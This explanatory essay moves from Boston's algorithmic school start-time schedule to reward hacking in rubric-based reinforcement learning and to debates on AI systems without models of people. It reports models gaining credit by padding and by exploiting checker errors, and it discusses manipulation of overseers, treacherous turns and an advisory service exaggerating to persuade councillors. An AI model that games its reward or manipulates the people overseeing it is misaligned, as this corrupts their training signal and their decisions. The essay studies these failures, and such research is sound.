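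A bus can serve two or three schools in a morning only if they start at different times, so start times affect how many buses a city needs. Boston had hardly changed its start times since 1990. About 74% of its high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. Teenagers from poorer families were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

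The MIT team scored each possible schedule with a formula of this kind:

total cost = *w*₁ × *c*₁ + *w*₂ × *c*₂ + *w*₃ × *c*₃ + …

Each *c* measures how badly the schedule does on one criterion. For example, *c*₁ might count the high school students who start before 8:00, and *c*₂ might estimate the cost of the buses. Each *w* is a weight the district chooses, much as the town's analyst chose a price for each lost home. The program searches for the schedule with the lowest total. It changes the start time of one or a few schools, keeps the change if the total falls, and continues until no such change lowers it. Then it tries again from other random schedules. About 10^120 schedules were possible, the same number Minsky gave for a complete search of chess. The program took about half an hour, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political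 Process* (2019).

Boston Public Schools first considered giving families the start times they wanted. It asked parents and school staff to rate every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a district presentation to the School Committee, reports answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but at one large elementary school every time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. One parent concluded that the district would be "an equal opportunity offender" whatever it chose. Satisfying preferences was also expensive, because each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses.

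The district therefore replaced the survey score with broader aims it had heard at public meetings. High school students should start after 8:00, elementary students should finish before 4:00, schools with many special education students should have priority, and any savings on buses should go to classrooms. The district also wanted the schedule to be fair to different groups. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a policy with similar aims.

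The resulting schedule was excellent by these criteria. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. Up to $18 million would go to classrooms. About 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the existing schedule, that was the most common start time only for white students, 39% of whom had it.

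### Was the objective wrong, or the process?

The schedule changed the start times of 84% of schools. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and some parents faced the cost of extra after-school care. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and protesters brought signs such as "Families over algorithms" to a School Committee meeting. On December 22, 2017, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new start times. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the new times had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Boston soon gave up on changing start times but kept the new bus routes.

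The formula could have included disruption. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and his colleagues list limiting change from the current times as one of the objectives it can represent. Officials had considered this too, and told the School Committee that they had chosen other goals over "minimizing overall change in the system". Unlike the architect who never thinks about noise, they left the criterion out deliberately.

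Including it would have required further decisions. Suppose the district had added one penalty point for every minute that a school's start time moved. Moving one school from 9:30 to 7:15 would add 135 points, the same as moving nine schools by 15 minutes each, though most parents would probably consider the single large move much worse. Squaring the minutes would give the large move 18,225 points and the nine small ones 2,025 in total, but somebody would then have to decide whether the large move was about nine times as bad.

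The survey could not settle this because it asked about each start time separately. A mother with three children could give her opinion of 7:15 and of 9:30, but not of having one child start at 7:15 and another at 9:30. Some families found that the new schedule would give them three different bus times, with their children leaving over the course of an hour and a half each morning.

Others blamed the city's political process rather than the algorithm. Ito recalls in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that he signed a newspaper article making this argument. He was a professor at MIT but had played no part in the project. The district had held 17 meetings, but these were about start times in general, and most families saw what would happen to their own school only after the Committee had approved the policy. One parent told the Committee that "you can't ask us what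 we want, then do what you want", according to the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS Parent*.

Ito later changed his mind about the protest, after the MIT researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although only about 15% of families in the school system were. He came to think most people would have agreed that the new schedule was better overall if they had understood its aims. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People also opposed the plan, because poorer households would find it harder to adjust. The protest was a poor guide to what Boston's families wanted, and so was the survey, because fewer parents responded at schools with many disadvantaged students.

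The evidence suggests that both the objective and the process were at fault. The objective gave too little weight to disruption, and the process kept the district from finding this out while it could still change the weights. Families could, for example, have tried draft schedules and seen what happened when they gave stability more weight. The *Boston Globe* later published a simulation that let readers do something like this. The district had been more cautious with the buses, removing 50 when the program would have made it possible to remove 120.

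A better process might still have ended in a protest. Wealthier neighbourhoods tended to have the later elementary school starts, so a schedule with fewer changes would have preserved more of the existing unfairness. People could also disagree about whether fairness meant sharing the popular start times equally, sharing the disruption equally, or giving each group the times it most needed. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) called the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict". Since the district never proposed a revised schedule, nobody knows whether different weights would have been acceptable.

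### Rewards from a program and rewards from a rubric

Boston's computer could count exactly how many students would start school before 8:00. A written test for answers to medical questions can go wrong in another way, because even a clear criterion can be hard to apply correctly.

Developers use these tests in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a reward for each, and is trained to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more often. With verifiable rewards, a program calculates the reward, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running software through a set of tests. If a model tries to factor 8051 sixteen times and succeeds four times, training makes the four successful attempts more likely and the other twelve less likely. This method has worked very well in mathematics and coding, where a program can often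 test the result.

For open-ended questions, developers can use a rubric in which each criterion has a weight. A second language model, the checker, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Here is an invented rubric for a question about a swollen leg, applied to two answers.

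| Criterion | Weight | Short, accurate answer | Long answer with a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists at least three possible causes | 5 | Met | Met |
| Advises the reader to see a doctor | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Contains no false medical statements | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Training on this rubric would favour the long answer. A doctor might agree, because it matters that someone with a swollen leg sees a doctor, or might think the false statement is far more dangerous than the missing advice. The rubric also has no criterion for length, so the model could add five paragraphs of padding without losing reward.

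### Wrong credits and missing criteria

A model is reward hacking when it gets a higher reward while moving away from what the reward was supposed to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for two causes. The checker might give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric might omit something important.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and separately on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, whose makers generated them automatically from reference answers. Some runs used a cheap but often wrong checker, GPT-4o-mini, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers assessed the results with a panel of three stronger language models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus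 4.6).

To measure the checker's mistakes, the researchers gave the panel the same answers and rubrics. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit and calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak checker | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
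| Strong checker | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak checker, a growing share of what the model learned was how to get credit it did not deserve. About 36% of the wrong credits were for criteria with several parts, only some of which the answer met. Another 35% were for points that the answer only implied or did not fully support. In the rest, the answer was on roughly the right subject but didn't make the required point. The strong checker made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

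To find out whether the rubric was incomplete, the researchers kept the judges the same and took the rubric away. The three panel models compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained with the strong checker. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

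| Rating without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model covered more of what the question called for, but its answers were nearly three times as long and made more false claims. The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or tedious. The researchers did not test this explanation by training a model on rubrics with a different balance.

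The "rubric-free" judges still had written instructions to consider the first five qualities in the table and pay special attention to false claims. The result shows that the same judges can reach opposite verdicts when they use detailed rubrics instead of a short list of general qualities. It doesn't show how many doctors or patients would agree with the verdict based on the general list, because no people compared the two models' answers. In a separate test, the panel agreed with medical and science experts on single criteria about as well as people usually agree with one another. That is some reason to trust the panel's use of the rubrics, but it is less relevant to the panel's overall preferences.

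Still, false claims and padding are faults in medical advice, and the three judges separately reached the same conclusion about both. It would be surprising if most patients preferred an answer that was almost three times as long and had more mistakes.

### Does rubric training help anyway?

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. The original model scored 0.214. After training with the strong checker it scored 0.316, so some of what it learned also helped it meet criteria it had not seen in training. With the weak checker, the score rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, still well above the original model's score.

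The original model could already meet many of the criteria when its instructions included the rubric. On the medical questions from the training collection, it scored 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, by the panel's strict marking. None of the trained models reached 0.75 without seeing the rubric. Like the freelance programming agents that needed the client's list of requirements, the original model mostly lacked information about what the examiner wanted.

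*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) found that the checker need not be very accurate. The researchers trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with different checkers, then had three leading language models score the results. Models trained with one inexpensive checker, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only one point out of 100 below those trained with the best checker, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. On a sample of medical tasks, Gemma cost $0.45 per thousand tasks, while one of the leading models cost $133.20 with the more thorough procedure the researchers used for scoring.

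A checker that agreed more often with the leading models did not always give better training results. One possible reason is that this kind of training compares answers to the same question. If a checker scores every answer 0.1 too high, the best answer still comes first. But if it gives extra credit only to long answers, the model learns to write long answers. Counting how often a checker is wrong does not distinguish these cases. The researchers did not establish which errors made training less effective, but they found that training with a very poor checker can make a model worse. The smallest model they trained, for example, scored well below where it started after training with one of these checkers.

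The two studies' results on weak checkers are compatible, though they seem to disagree. In the May study, even the weak checker produced more than half of the strong one's gain on HealthBench. Plesner and colleagues used different checkers and measured success mainly by how well the trained models met rubrics. If those rubrics omitted conciseness, a model could become steadily more long-winded without losing points for it. Their results are good evidence that training can tolerate errors in applying a rubric, but they don't show whether the rubrics were complete.

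### What better checking can fix

In Boston and in the language model studies, what people wanted, the written criteria, and the computer's decisions about whether a result met those criteria could all differ. Better checking brings the computer's decisions closer to the written criteria. In the medical runs of the May study, replacing the weak checker with the strong one reduced the share of new credits that were undeserved from as much as 65% to about 20%. Boston's program made almost no checking errors because it could count students and start times exactly, but parents still rejected the schedule.

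If a rubric does not mention padding, even a perfect checker will give a padded answer full marks. To detect the omission, someone has to compare the results with what people want, rather than with the rubric. Boston's parents did this when they read the schedule, and the panel did it when the researchers took the rubrics away. Once someone notices a missing criterion, they can add it, and the checker can apply it from then on. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults or updating the rubrics during training, but did not try either.

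The two kinds of failure are not completely separate. In both medicine and science, the strong checker more than halved the loss of overall quality, as rated by judges without rubrics, so some of the loss came from the weak checker's mistakes. But even with the strong checker, the judges rated the trained models below the originals.

How much weight a rubric gives to things an answer should avoid may also matter. Physicians gave them 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, where judges who used the rubrics agreed with judges who didn't on 58.5% of the questions. With the automatically generated rubrics, they agreed on only 27.8%. The questions also differed, so the weighting may not explain the whole gap.

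A developer could also drop the rubric and reward whatever a strong judge model prefers overall. That judge might penalise padding even if nobody had thought to mention it, but only because it had learned from people's writing what readers find useful. It would be a model of human judgment, and the model being trained could learn to exploit its mistakes.

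## Which tasks could an AI system without models of people take on?

Developers who worry that a model will exploit its judge's mistakes can supervise it more closely, or they can try to keep it from learning about people at all. In February 2021 Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the two authors of *Thoughts on Human Models*, discussed with Rohin Shah of DeepMind how much effort researchers should put into systems that know little about people. An edited transcript appears in Bensinger (2021), *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.)

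### Thinking about physics and thinking about people

Garrabrant thought it plausible that a very capable system would be much easier to align with what people intend if it reasoned only about physics. His main reason was that people could oversee it more easily. If overseers could look inside such a system and tell roughly what it was reasoning about, they could treat any reasoning about people as a warning sign. That reasoning would be normal in a system whose job includes predicting people, so overseers would have to distinguish honest prediction from the early stages of manipulation.

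Garrabrant guessed that after twenty years of serious work, researchers might be able to tell whether a superintelligent system was thinking about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of their telling whether a system thinking about humans meant to manipulate them. He pointed to work on credit scoring as a model for the check he wanted. Researchers who want a scoring program to ignore race can test whether an applicant's race can be recovered from the network's last layer, and train the network until it can't. Garrabrant wanted a much better version of this test that would detect thoughts about people in general.

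Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but he agreed that it is harder when a system's work is close to manipulation. He preferred to talk about how much a system models people, on a scale from 0 to 10, and thought this depends mainly on the task. A system that sells things will learn a lot about customers however its developers train it, while a system that solves physics problems can work with very little information about people. But even the physics system needs some information about human preferences to do something people want.

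### Feedback on results and feedback on process

Much of the discussion concerned iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal for training AI systems to learn from human experts who have AI assistants. The experts break a hard problem into smaller ones and oversee how the system works on them. Garrabrant argued that this oversight brings in information about people even when the problem is pure physics.

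Shah restated the point, and both participants provisionally accepted his version. Training a system only on its results can give it almost no information about people, but also giving it feedback on how it reached those results will give it a good deal, unless there is a correct way to judge reasoning that doesn't depend on human habits. Shah said he had not appreciated this before the conversation.

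When an AI system designs bridges, a simulator can test whether a design holds a 44-tonne lorry or collapses, but the results reveal little about engineers. An engineer who reads the system's reasoning, however, might write "I don't trust this weld" or "this step needs explaining". From enough comments like these, a system could learn what makes engineers suspicious and what reassures them.

Shah guessed that in physics, feedback on the process might give a system ten times as much information about humans, a number he admitted he had made up. In sales or marketing it might add 1%, because the task already contains so much of that information. Formal proofs are an exception, since feedback from a proof checker contains no information about mathematicians.

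A system that gets no feedback on its process has to discover for itself how to reason, and it may arrive at methods that nobody understands. Garrabrant compared this to running a large evolution, and was not sure whether it was more or less dangerous than filling a system with information about people. He argued that researchers should study both risks because they differ in kind. Shah thought IDA was far more likely to lead to a workable plan, so he would not have put resources into avoiding human models.

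### Would ignorance last?

Shah also doubted that ignorance of people would protect anyone from a far more capable system. He mostly accepted that it would help with a system only somewhat smarter than a human. Such a system could hardly carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can safely turn against people, without being able to predict them. But a vastly more intelligent physics system, if it had goals, might seek more resources. It would then have a reason to study the outside world, including people, and might learn about them very quickly.

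Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever. He imagined using them for a limited time to develop technology that would make a safer approach possible.

The worry depends on the system having goals beyond its task. But if the worry is right, checking the training data once would not be enough. Developers would have to keep checking what the system had learned since.

### One road, five kinds of test

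A system of more moderate ability is limited mainly by the need for somebody or something to apply the goal test. The town's road project contains all five kinds of test, and the system's role differs with each.

| Kind of test | Part of the project | What the system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | Designing a bridge that will carry the heaviest lorries | Solve it outright |
| Preset | Finding the cheapest route, counting homes and trees | Solve it after people set the prices |
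| Verdict | Drawing a line across the farm that the farmer likes | Propose options for her to judge |
| Shifting verdict | Landscaping the land between the road and the school | Propose options in rounds |
| Conflicting verdicts | Choosing among the three routes | Contribute calculations |

The bridge depends on steel, concrete and soil. The system could also work out how loud the road will be. On open ground, the noise from a steady line of traffic falls by about 3 decibels each time the distance doubles. If it is 70 decibels at 10 metres, it is about 61 at 80 metres. Anyone with a sound meter can check this once the road is open.

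Traffic forecasts are harder for the system, although a roadside counter will show whether they were right. A faster road attracts drivers who now go another way, and a formula that predicts what those drivers will do is a crude model of people. Engineers could run the formula separately and give the system only the result, say 1,200 lorries a day, but they would have to do so again for every route the system considered.

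Noise limits and prices have to come from people. If the town allows 58 decibels at the nearest house, the road must stay 160 metres away, and if it allows 55, the distance is 320 metres. For the choice of route, suppose that the town values each lost home at $250,000 but hasn't agreed on a value for a tree. With the costs, homes and trees given earlier for the three routes, the totals in millions of dollars are:

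| Value of each tree | Through the town | Through the wood | Across the farm | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 110.3 | 96.5 | 116.3 | Wood |
| $10,000 | 113.0 | 132.5 | 116.8 | Town |
| $30,000 | 119.0 | 212.5 | 117.8 | Farm |

The system can find the values per tree at which the answer changes, about $4,730 and $25,000, without information about what anyone thinks of trees. Residents who disagree about whether a tree is worth $8,000 or $20,000 would then learn that they don't need to settle it, because the route through the town has the lowest total either way.

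The choice of line across the farm depends on the farmer, who has a steady idea of which fields she least wants to lose but can't put it into a formula. The system can draw lines that meet the engineering limits and let her choose. If it draws *n* lines at random, she will on average prefer her favorite to a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of all the possible lines. That is 90% with 9 lines and 99% with 99. A system with a good model of her taste could search a million lines and show her only one, so working without a model mostly means taking more of her time.

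In return, she can more or less trust that a drawing that appeals to her is as good as it looks, if the system had no way to guess what she would like. Kumar and Garrabrant compared a system that does model its judges to a student who revises from past exam papers, whose high mark is weaker evidence that they know the subject.

The head teacher may stop liking a design for the land beside the school once she has seen another, as the architect's client did with her first plan. The system can handle this by showing the older designs again in each round and asking her to choose again, though the order of the designs could still influence her.

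The residents disagree about which of the three routes to choose. The system can calculate the cost of each route, the homes and trees it would destroy, and the noise at every address. If the residents adopt a voting rule, it can count the votes. But it can't choose the rule, and someone would have to tell it which effects to calculate. It couldn't infer from physics that 55 decibels is worse at night than at noon, or that a family might object to a road that separates their house from their church.

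### What 10,000 choices reveal

The farmer and the head teacher could save time by letting the system learn from their answers. The system would then gradually acquire a model of people, and it is possible to limit how fast this happens.

Suppose that people in the town compare 10,000 pairs of plans and the developers train the system on their choices. Each choice has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. All of them together carry at most 10,000 bits, which is 1,250 bytes, enough to store about 200 words of plain text. The true figure is lower if the choices are partly predictable. If the system could already predict each one with 90% accuracy, each would carry on average

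−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

or about 4,700 bits in total. Written comments on the system's reasoning would carry far more. English has very roughly one bit of information per letter, so 10,000 comments of 300 letters each could carry about 3 million bits.

The bound shows that a system that starts out ignorant of people cannot learn human psychology in detail from the choices alone, but it doesn't show that what the system does learn is harmless. It takes only 33 bits to single out one person among eight billion. If 10 bits are enough to record the value a resident places on a home, to about one part in a thousand, and another 10 are enough for a tree, then 10,000 bits can hold both values for 500 residents. That might be most of what a system needs to know to design a plan they would all approve, or a plan that only looked like one they would approve.

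The bound also covers only the choices, but the task material can reveal information about people too. Maps show schools and churches, and Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even an abstract puzzle contains a little information about its designer. A system that has already read a great deal of human writing may also need only a few choices to work out which familiar sort of person it is dealing with.

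A count of bits also doesn't measure what a system can work out from them. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program can derive very strong play from them with enough computation. In the 2021 discussion, one participant objected that shared information was too low a bar for saying that a system models people. Garrabrant replied that he had not meant it as the actual measure, and that the right one might be something like "logical mutual information", a concept nobody has yet worked out.

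The town could avoid most of this by keeping the choices out of training, but it would then have to start from nothing with every new project. A little information would still get through. If developers build twenty versions of the system and keep the one whose plans the inspectors like best, that selection conveys up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits. Kumar and Garrabrant recognised that such selection favours systems that fool their inspectors, but considered it a weaker pressure than training on human approval because it happens much less often.

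### A perfect model of every resident

Suppose instead that the town has a perfect model of everyone who lives there, which predicts how each person would rank the routes and respond to any argument. The rankings of the taxpayer, the householder and the naturalist would still produce a cycle of majority votes, which the model would predict correctly but not resolve.

A perfect model might find a compromise that everyone prefers, such as a fourth route or a payment to the farmer, much faster than public meetings would. But if no such compromise exists, better predictions will not produce one.

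A model might predict what the residents would decide after a year of discussion, but even if its predictions had never been wrong, the prediction would not be the residents' decision, just as a forecast that a candidate will win an election does not put the candidate in office. If the residents would all end up agreeing, the council would have a good reason to listen to the prediction. But people's verdicts can depend on which proposals they see first, so different discussions might end in different decisions, and someone would have to choose which discussion to simulate.

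A coin toss, by contrast, uses no information about the town, but if two residents agree to settle their dispute with one, the result has an authority that no forecast has. The town could similarly vote to accept whatever route a system recommends. The system's right to decide would then come from the vote, not its accuracy, and residents who deny that the council may decide would presumably also deny that it may delegate the decision. So when people dispute who has the authority to decide, a system that models people perfectly is no more entitled to settle the matter than one that doesn't model them at all.

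In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected people in power to keep making strategic decisions themselves for a more practical reason. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders give up little by making the final choice. He excepted decisions that have to be very fast, such as launching a defensive missile, but a town choosing a road has time to consider its options. This is a prediction about incentives, and it would be wrong if leaders found it easier to approve the first option suggested.

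### Systems trained without human data

The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from human writing and so contain models of people, which means they can't show directly what a system without such models could do. Even the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show whether a system that had never read human writing could have found it.

The evidence is much better for narrow tasks. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and games against itself, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. People had collected its training data, but the data were about proteins.

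In recent papers, "zero data" usually means that a method uses no new human examples, although its language model has already learned from human text. In methods such as *J-Zero* (2026), the model sets problems, solves them and judges the solutions.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started without any data, using two neural networks with random initial settings. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple programming language. A computer runs the programs, and the other network, the learner, practises predicting their output one byte at a time.

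The difficult part was deciding which programs to reward. The researchers rewarded programs that pushed the learner further in the direction in which it had recently been improving. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. Output that the learner has mastered hardly changes it, and random output pushes it in no consistent direction, so programs that produce either get little reward.

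The researchers then tested the learner on English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily on all of them as the researchers used more computing power. Improvement was much slower when they drew the programs from a fixed random distribution instead of letting the generator adapt. They suggest that the learner picks up very general patterns, such as copying and nesting, which appear in almost any kind of data.

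This is a proof of concept. The network predicts bytes a little better, which is far from being able to design a bridge. A small amount of human information also influenced the learner, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate partly by how well it predicted web text. Still, this is the clearest evidence so far that a system can acquire broadly useful abilities before it has seen anything people wrote. It might not remain ignorant of people, since it can also learn new patterns from examples that someone shows it.

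An older approach uses no neural networks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that searches for the shortest set of rules that explains some data. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which test reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. A variant rediscovered known differential equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements, a task much like Balmer's. The programmers wrote in some basic ideas for recognising patterns, but no part of the program predicts what people want.

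Investors have begun to back far more ambitious attempts. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company's system will learn everything from its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that also learn from experience rather than "from us" (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

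So far these are only aims, and neither company is trying to build a system that avoids learning about people. An agent that learns from experience will learn about people if it encounters any. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video, but this holds only if that world has no people in it.

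In 2021 Shah was inclined to bet against training a system to do good scientific reasoning in general without having it learn from humans, because learning from humans is so much easier. Work since then has not proved him wrong. He also agreed with another participant, Steve Byrnes, that a system that can't deal with people would probably be uncompetitive. Garrabrant conceded that such systems had only a small chance of being enough to "save the world", but thought that chance large enough to justify the research.

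### Knowing about people without wanting anything from them

Other researchers accept that useful systems will know about people, and look for other ways to remove the danger. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They argued that a system can model agents, including humans, without being an agent itself.

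*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training might achieve this. Most of the training text would carry a label identifying who made each claim and when. If a builder claims in a brochure that a new road will never flood, the system would learn that the builder said so, not that it is true. Training would never reward a prediction for what happens after someone reads it, so the system would have no incentive to influence its readers.

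Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training of this kind is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They specify what the labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it, so nobody can yet test the whole design.

Scientist AI would therefore model people. Its builders want it to predict people's plans, including their deceptions, and to block actions that are too likely to cause harm. People would still have to define harm and decide how likely is too likely, which makes this a preset test. Scientist AI also lacks the safeguard that Garrabrant wanted. An honest predictor of people would contain a detailed representation of deception, so inspectors who found one inside a Scientist AI could not treat it as a warning, and the system's safety would have to come from the way it was trained.

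Drexler proposed using many specialised AI services to do the work that others imagined a single general agent doing. He wanted some of these services to contain models of human approval, learned from news, fiction, law and philosophy. These services could help designers notice concerns they had overlooked, such as a family's walk to church. He thought predicting approval might be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

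Drexler's outline of a design service shows how the two approaches might be combined. One component talks to the client, another turns the conversation into technical specifications, and a third generates designs and tests them against the specifications. Only the components that deal with the client need much knowledge of people. In principle, the component that designs the town's bridge could have none, although Drexler did not require this and thought that broad knowledge was safe in a system with a narrow task.

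He also suggested a way to stop an advisory service from learning how to persuade its clients. Suppose a service recommends the route through the wood, which would save 190 more homes than the route through the town. The council has a 30% chance of accepting the advice if the service describes the route honestly, and an 80% chance if it exaggerates. If developers score the service by the number of extra homes it can expect to save, it scores 0.3 × 190 = 57 for honesty and 0.8 × 190 = 152 for exaggeration. The service can therefore raise its score by studying the councillors.

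Drexler proposed instead scoring the advice by what would happen if the council followed it. The score is then 190 in both cases, so the service gains nothing from knowing how councillors think. But he warned that companies competing for customers may reward whatever advice people find most appealing, which would make knowledge of councillors useful again.
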